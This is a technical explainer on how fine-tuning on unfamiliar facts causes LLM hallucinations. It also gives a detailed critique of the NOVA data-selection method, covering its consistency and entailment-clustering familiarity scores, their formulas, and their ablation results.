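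### Ignoring the subject of the question

The facts in those experiments were new to the model. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that tuning on facts a model has already seen can also do harm if it has stored them poorly. They pre-trained a small model on artificial facts, some of which appeared far more often than others, then tuned it to answer questions about facts from that pre-training data. Tuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy on other questions than tuning on the least frequent ones. The gap shrank as they lengthened pre-training and the model stored the rare facts more firmly.

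Their explanation concerns attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to a language model's next one. A model asked for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor, can use what it has stored about him or rely on the word "occupation" and give a common one. If it has little stored about him, the word "occupation" predicts the target answer, "actor", better than his name does. Training then shifts attention away from the name.

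Ghosal and colleagues prove this for a transformer with a single layer. They define the salience of a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and answer $a$ as

$$S(s, r, a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ turns a token into a vector and $W_V$ is the matrix in which the model stores its facts. Salience measures how strongly the subject alone points to the answer, and it grows with the number of times the fact appears in pre-training. A training step changes the attention weights in proportion to

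$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\left(\phi(s)\phi(p_r)^\top - \phi(p_r)\phi(p_r)^\top\right)$$

Here $p_r$ is the token that marks the type of question, and $s_{\text{rel}}$ and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measure how much the subject and the question type each help to produce the right answer. Attention moves towards whichever helps more. If that is the question type, attention moves away from all subjects at once, because $p_r$ occurs in every question of that type. When attention to a fact's subject drops below a threshold inversely proportional to the fact's salience, the model no longer outputs the fact, although it is still stored in $W_V$. Less salient facts therefore stop being output first.

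An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model supports this. Ghosal and colleagues selected questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them into two halves by how popular their subjects were on Wikipedia. Both halves had the same question types and answers. The test questions had other answers, so a model could not score by repeating those three. Accuracy was 44.5% after tuning on popular subjects and 37.4% after tuning on obscure ones. The model tuned on popular subjects also had higher attention to the subject of the question. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and tuning on popular subjects helped on the more obscure ones.

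### When a whole type of question is unfamiliar

If the damage spreads through the question type, it should be worst for types with no familiar examples to counteract it. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They made 2,000 of these people known to Qwen2.5-1.5B by continuing its pre-training on facts about them, and kept half of the 2,000 for testing. The 1,000 people left out of pre-training remained unknown. The researchers then tuned the model on questions that used only known people for three attributes and only unknown people for the fourth.

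Accuracy on the fourth attribute fell by roughly half or more compared with a model tuned only on known people. It fell from 54.9% to 25.2% when the attribute was the birth year and from 44.2% to 17.9% when it was the university. On the other three attributes, accuracy fell by at most about three points, partly because the training data still included known examples of them. Larger models had the same problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by an average of 74% of its original value.

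The damage also came quickly, with a single epoch cutting the small model's accuracy on the affected attribute by about half. Early stopping had prevented nearly all the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, but their datasets mixed known examples with unknown ones.

Dang and colleagues also replaced only part of the data for one attribute with unknown examples, starting at 5%. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy declined slowly until unknown examples dominated, and then sharply. When they deleted the known examples, even a small number of unknown ones greatly reduced accuracy. Some of this loss could be because the deletion left fewer training examples of that type of question, but accuracy on a separate set of real questions also fell faster than when they kept the known examples.

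Attention to the person's name fell as accuracy dropped. To test whether attention was a cause, the team added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. This substantially reduced the damage on the affected attribute and on the real questions. On the real questions, however, attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty, even though accuracy improved, so attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

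Training on unfamiliar facts hurt performance more on questions with similar wording than on questions with the same meaning. After the model trained on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, its performance on the same task fell by 25.6%. It fell by 16.6% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by 6.7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words.

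### Whether the accounts conflict

Kang and colleagues mostly explain errors on questions the model could never answer, while Kaplan and colleagues explain errors on questions it could answer before tuning. A model might invent a birth year for Marta Hollenbeck because it has learned to guess. It might also place Milan in Greece because training on facts about Bergadena has disturbed what it knew. Only the second error is a hallucination in Kaplan and colleagues' narrow sense. The two accounts are compatible to that extent, and a single training run could produce both kinds of error.

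Learned guessing and interference are rival explanations only for errors on facts the model used to recall. Kaplan and colleagues argue that learned guessing should do the same damage whatever the new places are called, because the model sees equally many unknown facts either way. This argument counts against a general habit of answering everything, but it is weaker against Kang and colleagues' version, in which the guess depends on how unfamiliar a question looks. A model can easily tell Loc_fcfb46ee from a city, so it could learn to guess for such identifiers and still answer as before for Milan. It has no such clue with Bergadena, which looks like a city name. The wrong answers might show which explanation is right, since guessing should produce answers that follow the overall mix of countries in the new data, while interference should produce answers that come from the most similar new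 places.

The results for random identifiers are also hard to explain with Ghosal and colleagues' one-layer theory. Questions about the identifiers had the same wording as questions about real places, and the model had nothing stored about the identifiers, so training on them should have drawn attention away from every place name. Yet it did very little harm. Known facts in the training data may have offset the effect, or a deep network may learn to ignore some subjects but not others.

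Interference between names doesn't fully explain the hallucinations either. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the unknown people had the same kind of names as the known ones, yet most of the damage stayed within one type of question. Similar subjects and similar wording both seem to matter, but no experiment covered here varies the two together.

### Which examples to remove, and how many

If guessing is the main problem, unfamiliar examples are dangerous because their targets give answers instead of refusals. The model's blind guess depends on the mix of these targets, not their number, so deleting a random half of them would leave the guess unchanged, though the model would get less practice at making it. Deleting all of them would stop training the model to guess but wouldn't teach it to refuse, since the remaining targets would still mostly be confident answers. Every training set in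 Kang and colleagues' quiz experiments included unfamiliar questions, so their results don't show how a model trained without them would respond to a question about Hollenbeck.

Interference makes an unknown fact dangerous when its subject resembles subjects the model knows. A biography of someone with an ordinary name would be a risk, but an unfamiliar product code probably would not. Removing only some of the unknown facts helps, but less than proportionally. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the disturbance grows with the square root of the number of new facts, so a filter would have to remove three-quarters of them to halve it. Under the displacement account, which has the least support, only the number of new facts would matter, not which ones a filter removed.

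Ghosal and colleagues' results show that training on facts a model has seen and can sometimes recall can also lead to hallucination. A filter that removes only unknown facts would keep these examples. But developers may not need to remove every poor example. Training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the most popular half, apparently because the familiar examples in the random half counteracted the others. The results also don't show that only the best-known facts are worth keeping, because the "popular" half is a broad category. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, MaybeKnown examples worked better than HighlyKnown ones.

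Dang and colleagues' results suggest that partial filtering could backfire. A filter that ranks a whole dataset by familiarity might discard most examples of a difficult type of question and leave only a few, all of them unknown to the model. In their study, even a very small amount of such data did severe damage. A developer could guard against this by checking each type of question separately, although instruction data rarely divides into types as clear as birth years and universities.

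## Measuring familiarity with an instruction by the consistency of sampled answers

SliCK's exact matching does not suit instruction data, because a model can explain photosynthesis correctly without matching the target response word for word. To find unfamiliar examples to remove, a developer can instead check whether the model's sampled answers agree with one another, without comparing them to the target.

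Si and colleagues presented NOVA at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2025. Its first step, Internal Consistency Probing (ICP), measures how consistent a model's sampled answers to an instruction are. ICP is based on the assumption that a model gives similar answers when it knows a subject and varied answers when it is guessing. NOVA then compares the answers with the target response in a separate step.

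### From majority votes to hidden states

The idea comes from self-consistency, a method for improving reasoning that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The model works through the same problem several times, and its final answer is the one it reaches most often. Other researchers then used agreement among sampled answers to detect hallucinations.

Agreement is easy to count when the answers are numbers, but harder when they are sentences. One common measure, Rouge-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "She was born in Linz in 1841" and "She was born in Linz in 1850" score 0.86 out of 1, although they contradict each other. "Her life began at Linz in 1841" agrees with the first sentence but scores only 0.43 against it.

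*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's hidden states instead. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the network. The state of an answer's last token can draw on all the tokens before it, so it can summarize the whole answer. Answers with the same meaning should then have similar states, even if they are worded differently.

For each question, Chen and colleagues sampled 10 answers at a temperature of 0.5 and took the last token's state from a middle layer. They then calculated a score, EigenScore, that rises as the states spread out:

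$$E = \frac{1}{K} \log \det(S + \alpha I)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, $S$ is a $K \times K$ matrix that measures how closely the states of each pair of answers align, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ is 0.001.

They tested how well EigenScore separated a model's wrong answers from its right ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. EigenScore beat Rouge-L by up to 5.6 points on CoQA and 8.9 points on SQuAD. But both datasets put a passage with the answer in the prompt, so these gains are weak evidence about parametric knowledge. On questions without a passage, EigenScore did best on Natural Questions, but a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own words did best on TriviaQA, where most answers have only one or two words.

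### How ICP turns ten answers into one number

Si and colleagues moved this idea from checking a model's answers to choosing its training data. ICP goes through these steps for every instruction in a dataset:

1. Put the instruction to the base model, with a few sample instructions and answers in the prompt, and sample 10 answers at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Take the hidden state of each answer's last token from the last layer. For LLaMA-3-8B, this is a vector of 4,096 numbers.
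3. Compute the covariance matrix of the ten vectors, which describes how far they spread and in which directions.
4. Summarise the spread as a single number, the differential entropy. A higher number means less agreement, and so less familiarity.

For answers with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ and mean $\mu$, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (e_i - \mu)(e_i - \mu)^\top$$

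Differential entropy extends Shannon's measure of uncertainty to continuous quantities. If the vectors follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, it is

$$F_{\text{ins}} = G + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log \lambda_i, \qquad G = \frac{d}{2}\left(1 + \log 2\pi\right)$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the vectors along $d$ perpendicular directions, and $G$ is a constant that depends only on $d$. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the determinant of $\Sigma$, which is the product of the eigenvalues and grows with the volume the answers occupy. The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but if half the answers name Punta Gorda and half name Belmopan, the vectors will probably form two clumps, which a normal distribution describes badly.

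As an invented example, suppose four answers about Marta Hollenbeck have the vectors (4, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (3, 2). In the first coordinate, the squared distances from the mean are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. Dividing by $K - 1 = 3$ gives a variance of 0.67. The second coordinate has the same variance and their covariance is 0, so both eigenvalues are 0.67. The determinant is 0.44, and half its logarithm is −0.41. Adding $G$, which is 2.84 in two dimensions, gives an entropy of 2.43.

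Now suppose four answers about why leaves turn yellow have the vectors (3.1, 2), (2.9, 2), (3, 2.1) and (3, 1.9). Their mean is the same as before, but each vector is only a tenth as far from it, so the variances are a hundred times smaller. The entropy is −2.17. (Differential entropy, unlike Shannon's original measure, can be negative.) ICP would correctly rate the question about leaves as the more familiar one.

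### A determinant that is always zero

The example works because four points can vary along both of its dimensions. But ten points in 4,096 dimensions vary along at most nine directions once the mean is subtracted, so the variance along the other 4,087 is exactly zero. The determinant is therefore zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Applied literally, the entropy formula gives every instruction in the dataset the same score, including the questions about leaves and Hollenbeck.

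The usual remedy is to add a small number to every eigenvalue, which is what $\alpha$ does in EigenScore. The 10-by-10 matrix also leaves out the thousands of empty directions. Chen and colleagues centre each vector on the average of its own coordinates, whereas a covariance matrix between answers would subtract the average answer. Ten identical answers then leave one large eigenvalue and nine equal to 0.001, which still gives a low score. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a later version of EigenScore that also adds 0.001 before taking logarithms.

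Neither the preprint of NOVA nor the ACL version mentions such a term. Both also print a different final formula, in which Si and colleagues add up the eigenvalues themselves and not their logarithms:

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i + G$$

This sum is half the total variance of the answers, which is finite and a reasonable measure of spread, but it isn't differential entropy. The missing logarithm could be a misprint. However, Si and colleagues also write that the score approaches $G$ when the answers agree. This is true of the printed sum, because every eigenvalue shrinks to zero, but not of the entropy, which falls without limit. Si and colleagues promise code in both versions but don't describe the calculation further, so it is unclear from the text which quantity produced the published results.

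The choice can change the ranking. For example, the answers in a third set, (5, 2), (1, 2), (3, 2.01) and (3, 1.99), differ a lot in the first coordinate and hardly at all in the second.

| Set of answers | Variance in each direction | Differential entropy | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight (leaves) | 0.0067 and 0.0067 | −2.17 | 2.84 |
| Scattered (Hollenbeck) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2.43 | 3.50 |
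| Stretched | 2.67 and 0.00007 | −1.48 | 4.17 |

The stretched set is almost as consistent as the tight one when measured by entropy, but it is the least consistent of the three under the printed formula.

Adding 0.001 to the full matrix would not fix NOVA either. The 4,087 empty directions would contribute about −14,100 and $G$ about 5,800, so the score would be close to −8,300 for every instruction. The instructions would still be in the right order, since the nine remaining directions would separate them. But NOVA later divides its other familiarity measure by this score, and a negative divisor would reverse that measure's ranking. Whatever Si and colleagues computed, a developer reproducing ICP has to choose a formula and check that it gives sensible values.

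### How much the measure and its settings matter

Si and colleagues tested ICP indirectly. They replaced it with other measures of agreement, used each version of NOVA to select 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 (Alpaca's instructions with answers by GPT-4), and tuned LLaMA-3-8B on the selection. They calculated each tuned model's FActScore on BioGEN, a set of 500 requests for biographies. Every model in their main comparison answered all the requests, so how refusals are treated does not affect that comparison.

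| Measure of agreement | FActScore on BioGEN |
|---|---|
| Hidden states (ICP) | 50.5 |
| Vectors from an outside embedding model | 49.8 |
| Perplexity | 48.4 |
| Rouge-L | 47.9 |
| None (rest of NOVA only) | 47.6 |

An embedding model turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, and this test used one from OpenAI. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of the model's own answers are under the model, so a low value means high confidence. Rouge-L was hardly better than leaving out the measure, which fits its weakness with reworded sentences.

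The outside embedding model achieved most of what the hidden states did, falling 0.7 points short. Si and colleagues attribute this gap to detail that the model loses when it turns its internal states into words. They may be right, but they give only one score per variant, without error ranges. When they changed only the size of the language model that NOVA uses to compare answers with the target, the score varied between 49.4 and 51.2 with no clear trend, so a difference of 0.7 points is too small to show that hidden states are better.

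The choice of layer raises a similar doubt. The last layer gave 50.5, the middle layer 49.8 and the first layer 48.9. Averaging the states of all the tokens in an answer, instead of using only the last token's, gave 49.5. A first-layer state has had little processing and probably contains little about the meaning of a whole answer, yet it did slightly better than perplexity. Either fairly crude information is enough for much of the benefit, or these differences are mostly noise.

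Temperature had a larger effect, but mainly at 0. The FActScore was 43.6 at a temperature of 0, 48.9 at 0.2, 50.5 at 0.7, 49.8 at 1.0 and 49.5 at 1.3. At 0, the ten answers are identical, so every instruction gets the same consistency score. Si and colleagues got almost the same FActScore, 43.7, when they removed both of NOVA's familiarity measures. At a very high temperature, the answers may vary by chance even when the subject is familiar to the model.

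Sampling more answers per instruction also raised the score, up to about ten, after which it levelled off. Ten answers for each of Alpaca's instructions make about 520,000. The developer must regenerate them for each new base model, but they don't slow down the finished model. The example instructions in the prompt mattered mainly for the weaker base model. Without them, the score fell from 43.6 to 41.9 for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and from 50.3 to 50.1 for LLaMA-3-8B. The weaker model may know the relevant facts but often fail to express them without examples to follow.

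All these versions reduce an answer to a single vector. Long biographies sampled for the same person may agree on the profession but disagree on every date, and a single vector can obscure that difference. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion* (2026) describes a hallucination detector that avoids this compression by measuring, for each token, how much the internal states vary across the network's layers. The detector then learns which patterns along the whole sequence go with factual errors. Unlike ICP, it needs training examples.

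### When the model repeats a mistake

ICP treats agreement among sampled answers as a sign of knowledge, so it fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often this happens. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same thing. They compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

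Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing detectors find self-consistent errors. One detector was semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, its AUROC was 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly below chance. Much of that gap follows from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have the lowest possible entropy. It was less predictable that a classifier they trained on the model's hidden states would also have a lower AUROC on self-consistent errors, at 0.79 compared with 0.92. Using hidden states therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The study used instruction-tuned models, whereas ICP samples from a base model, which may repeat its mistakes less often.

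Chen and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2024 and tried to make the model less overconfident by cutting off the most extreme values in its hidden states, the top and bottom 0.2%. NOVA's published method does not include this step.

Suppose a base model always named Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District. Its ten answers would barely differ, so ICP would rate the instruction as very familiar, even though the target, Punta Gorda, contradicts what the model has stored. Comparing the answers with the target would catch this error, because none of the ten would match. This check requires a correct target, and a target written by another model could contain the same mistake. Such shared mistakes may be uncommon. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. However, this is only one pair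 of models, and models with more similar training data might share more errors.

### When a request has many good answers

A request for a poem about autumn causes the opposite failure. A model that knows plenty about autumn and poetry will still write ten different poems, perhaps one about a harvest and another about fog. The poems' hidden states spread out, so ICP rates the instruction as unfamiliar. Disagreement indicates missing knowledge only when a question has few right answers, and requests for stories, advice, company names and recommendations have many.

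Si and colleagues ranked Alpaca by familiarity, using ICP together with the comparison with the target, and their examples fit this pattern. The top-ranked example asks for a word opposite in meaning to "assured", and its target is "Doubtful". The last-ranked example asks for five songs for a summer night's party, and its target lists songs by Billie Eilish, Ed Sheeran and Drake, among others. A recent base model has almost certainly seen a great deal of text about these singers, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the low rank. Si and colleagues call the instruction open-ended and the target very subjective. When they added a score for quality, the last-ranked example was again open-ended, a request to describe how to impress a customer. These single examples don't show how many such requests the filter discards.

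Comparing the answers with the target can't fix this failure and probably makes it worse. Ten good poems will match the target poem no better than they match each other, so the example scores badly on both measures. A developer could rank open-ended requests only against one another, or exempt requests that need little factual recall. Both approaches require a way to identify those requests, and the spread of the answers can't provide one. Ten poems about Marta Hollenbeck would also differ, partly because poems vary and partly because the model knows nothing about her. The BioGEN results wouldn't show the damage, since every prompt in that test asks for a biography.

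ICP's score does not depend on the target response, even when a question has one right answer. For example, ten explanations sampled from the model of why leaves turn yellow may agree closely, while the target, written by an expert, mentions an enzyme that appears in none of them. ICP would rate this instruction as familiar, although the target would train the model on a fact it may not know.

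## Measuring familiarity with a target answer by clustering sampled answers

ICP does not use the target response, so NOVA assesses it with a second measure, Semantic Equivalence Identification (SEI). SEI estimates what share of the base model's ten answers to the instruction mean the same as the target.

SEI compares the texts by meaning, using a technique from earlier work on semantic entropy, rather than by hidden states as ICP does. Si and colleagues argue that the base model's hidden states represent the target poorly because the model did not write it.

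### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to estimate how unsure a language model is about a question. Users care about what an answer means, but a model assigns a separate probability to each way of wording it. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of these three wordings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Combining the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

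In general, the probability of a meaning $c$ for a question $x$ is the total probability of all the answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues used entailment to decide which answers belong in the same cluster. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts that entail each other mean the same thing. They used DeBERTa-large, a natural language inference (NLI) model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and put two answers in the same cluster only if the label was entailment in both directions. They joined the question to each answer before the test, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and cannot entail "The capital of France is Paris". When they checked the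 method by hand on 300 answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied the idea to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model confabulates when it answers without enough knowledge, so its sampled answers to the same question may contradict each other. Not all hallucinations are confabulations, since a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

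As with ICP, widely varying answers don't always mean that knowledge is missing. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) separates two kinds of uncertainty about meaning. Semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in a given model's answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information and is much harder to estimate for a model with billions of parameters.

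### From clusters to a score

SEI borrows the clusters but not the entropy. For each training example, it works like this:

1. Test every pair of the ten sampled answers for entailment in both directions. Si and colleagues use DeBERTa-large-mnli, an NLI model with about 0.3 billion parameters.
2. Put answers that entail each other into the same cluster.
3. Test the target response against each of the ten answers in the same way.
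4. For each cluster, calculate the share of its answers that match the target, and assign the target to the cluster with the highest share.
5. Divide the size of that cluster by ten.

If cluster $m$ has $k_m$ answers, of which $k'_m$ match the target $r$, the score is

$$F_{\text{res}}(r) = \frac{k_{m^*}}{\sum_m k_m}, \qquad m^* = \arg\max_m \frac{k'_m}{k_m}$$

Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of Toledo District. Of ten sampled answers, six give Punta Gorda, three give Belmopan and one gives Dangriga. The target answer is Punta Gorda, and the NLI model matches it with five of the six Punta Gorda answers but misses the sixth because of its wording. The shares of matching answers in the three clusters are 5/6, 0 and 0, so the target joins the cluster of six and scores 0.6. The missed match does not lower the score because the whole cluster counts. If the target were Belmopan, it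 would score 0.3, but the semantic entropy of the ten answers is 0.90 for either target.

The score resembles the share of correct sampled answers in SliCK, but it compares answers by meaning instead of requiring an exact match. SEI also samples only ten answers, while SliCK samples 160 across ten prompts. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, the share in a sample of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a second run could easily give 0.4 or 0.8.

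The rule for choosing a cluster can also produce a very misleading score. Suppose the tenth answer is "Punta Gorda, a town on the coast" instead of Dangriga. The NLI model leaves it in a cluster of its own, since the other answers don't mention the coast. The target does mention the coast, so the NLI model matches it with the tenth answer and also, less strictly, with four of the six plain answers. Because 1/1 is a higher share than 4/6, the target joins the cluster of one and scores 0.1, although seven of the ten answers named the right town. Using the share of all ten answers that match the target would give 0.5, both here and in the previous example.

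A perfect NLI model would never cause this problem. If A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C, so a target should match either every answer in one cluster or no answer at all. The vote in step 4 therefore matters only when the NLI model's judgements are inconsistent. They often will be, because the procedure compares 55 pairs of texts for each example, and at the accuracy Kuhn and colleagues measured on TriviaQA, about four of those judgements would be wrong.

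Inconsistent judgements also make the clusters uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. If the model matches answers A with B and B with C, but not A with C, starting from B gives one cluster and starting from A gives two. Si and colleagues test every pair but don't explain how they form clusters when the judgements conflict.

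Their equations also omit the instruction, which Kuhn and colleagues attach to every answer. Without it, an NLI model has little basis for matching "Doubtful" with "The opposite of assured is doubtful".

### When the target matches nothing

If no sampled answer matches the target, every share is zero and the formula does not identify a single cluster. Si and colleagues write that the score will be close to 0 in this case, but their equations contain no rule that produces that score.

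A literal implementation could badly misjudge a target that matches none of the clusters. When several values tie for the maximum, the standard function in numerical software such as NumPy returns the position of the first one. The target would then join the first cluster and take its score from that cluster's size. If the clusters contained 6, 3 and 1 answers, and the first sampled answer was always in the first cluster, an unmatched target would score 0.46 on average.

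The result is worst when a model repeats a mistake. If all ten answers name Belmopan, they form one cluster, and a target answer of Punta Gorda would score 1.0. ICP would miss this conflict too. A developer can prevent the false score by setting it to 0 whenever nothing matches the target. It's unclear from the published equations whether Si and colleagues' code does this.

### Dividing one measure by the other

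NOVA combines its two familiarity measures into a single score for an instruction $q$ and target $r$:

$$F_{\text{familiarity}}(q, r) = \frac{F_{\text{res}}(r)}{F_{\text{ins}}(q)}$$

The numerator is the score from SEI, and the denominator is ICP's measure of how widely the sampled answers spread. An example should rank high if many answers match the target and the answers barely vary. This works only if the measure of spread is always positive, but differential entropy can be negative.

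The invented vectors for the questions about yellow leaves and Marta Hollenbeck show the problem. Suppose three of the four answers about leaves match the target, but only one of the four about Hollenbeck does.

| | Leaves | Hollenbeck |
|---|---|---|
| Target familiarity | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Spread as differential entropy | −2.17 | 2.43 |
| Combined score | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Spread by the formula as printed | 2.84 | 3.50 |
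| Combined score | 0.26 | 0.07 |

With true entropy, the obscure illustrator ranks above the leaves, because the entropy can be negative and dividing by a negative number turns a good match into a low score. The formula Si and colleagues print for the spread adds up the variances instead of their logarithms, and it gives the right order.

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the usual fix to the entropy would make matters worse. Adding 0.001 to every variance brings the entropy close to −8,300 for every instruction. A target that all ten sampled answers match would then score about −0.00012, while one that none match would score 0, the highest possible score, so the filter would select the least familiar targets first. This probably did not happen to Si and colleagues, because their ranking put the request for the opposite of "assured" first and the request for party songs last.

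The printed formula keeps the score positive, but its constant $G$ may be so large that ICP has little effect on the ranking. $G$ is about 5,812 at 4,096 dimensions, and the part of the denominator that varies between instructions is half the total variance of the ten hidden states. Si and colleagues don't report that variance. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the ten answers, half the total variance is about 20, which changes the denominator by less than half a per cent. The smallest step in target familiarity, from 0.9 to 1.0, changes the numerator by 11%, so ICP could never overturn SEI's order. If the standard deviation is 1, half the variance is 2,048. An instruction with almost no variance and a target familiarity of 0.8 could then outrank one with that variance and a target familiarity of 1.0, but a target familiarity of 0.5 would still be too low.

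Si and colleagues ran ablation tests, removing one part of NOVA at a time, but these don't settle whether the constant dominates the spread. Removing ICP lowered the FActScore from 50.5 to 47.6, so the spread clearly affected the selection, but it may have done so only by breaking ties. With ten answers, SEI's score can take only eleven values, so thousands of examples may tie at the top, and the strictest setting keeps only about 2,600. Even a tiny difference in the denominator could decide which of the tied examples the model trains on.

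When a target answer matches no cluster of sampled answers, SEI gives the example a score of 0. The combined score is then also 0, however much the sampled answers vary, so ICP cannot break ties among these examples in NOVA's ranking.

A developer could avoid all these problems by ranking the examples separately on each measure and averaging the two ranks, because ranks don't depend on sign or scale. NOVA already does this when it combines familiarity with quality.

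### How much the clusters contribute

Si and colleagues tried several replacements for SEI in the same way as for ICP, leaving the rest of NOVA unchanged.

| Comparison with the target | FActScore on BioGEN |
|---|---|
| Entailment clusters (SEI) | 50.5 |
| K-means on vectors from an outside embedding model | 48.5 |
| None (rest of NOVA only) | 48.3 |
| K-means on the base model's hidden states | 47.8 |
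| Voting on the text of the answers, without clusters | 47.3 |

K-means is an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of groups by distance. Two of the three replacements did worse than making no comparison with the target, and the third was only 0.2 points better, so a poor measure of target familiarity may be no better than none. Voting on the text probably fails because free-form answers rarely share the same wording, which leaves almost every target without a match. The result for hidden states fits Si and colleagues' argument that these states poorly represent text the model didn't generate, although the differences among the replacements are small.

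The weakness of k-means may have more to do with the algorithm than with the vectors, because k-means always produces a preset number of groups, even if all ten answers agree. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic clusters with clusters a person made by hand. One method grouped embedding vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points close together and needs no fixed number of groups. Two others judged entailment, one with an NLI model and one with a large language model. Agreement with the human clusters ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 depending on the measure, and no method was best on every measure. Embeddings with a distance threshold might therefore have done about as well in NOVA as entailment did, but Si and colleagues tested only k-means.

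The table also lacks the simplest alternative, which is to use the NLI model to count how many of the ten answers match the target, without clustering them. Without that comparison, the table doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the clusters or just from comparing meanings.

A better judge of entailment made little difference:

| Judge of entailment | Parameters (billions) | Trained on Alpaca | Trained on Alpaca-GPT4 |
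|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 0.1 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| DeBERTa-large (the default) | 0.3 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 0.7 | 50.1 | 51.2 |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 1.3 | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 50.2 | 50.0 |

Si and colleagues conclude that a small NLI model is good enough and saves the cost of calling GPT-4o. This is reasonable for their setting, since the smallest model in the table is within about a point of the default. But the test is indirect, because it measures the tuned model's biographies rather than whether the judges group the answers correctly. Only the top 5% of examples are used, and most of these may be short, easy targets on which all the judges agree. If so, the judges could disagree widely about long answers without changing the result much.

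### Why long answers rarely match

Mutual entailment suits short answers such as "Punta Gorda" or "Doubtful", which usually make one claim. Longer answers make many claims, and two of them entail each other only if each supports every claim in the other. Suppose one biography of Hollenbeck gives her birthplace, her apprenticeship and the number of plates she made, and another gives the same birthplace and apprenticeship but omits the plates. The first entails the second, but the correct label in the other direction is neutral, because the second doesn't give the number of plates. SEI therefore treats the two biographies as different, just as it would if they disagreed about everything.

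If two answers each make $n$ claims, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of support from the other answer, the chance that the answers entail each other is $0.9^{2n}$, which falls quickly as $n$ grows.

| Claims in each answer | Chance of mutual entailment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.5% |

Real claims are not independent, and models often repeat whole sets of facts together, so the true decline is probably slower. But a model could know nearly everything in a 20-claim target and still rarely write an answer that matches it. Its ten answers would form ten clusters of one, and the target's SEI score could only be 0.1 if one of them matched it and 0 if none did. A target about a subject the model knew nothing about would get about the same score.

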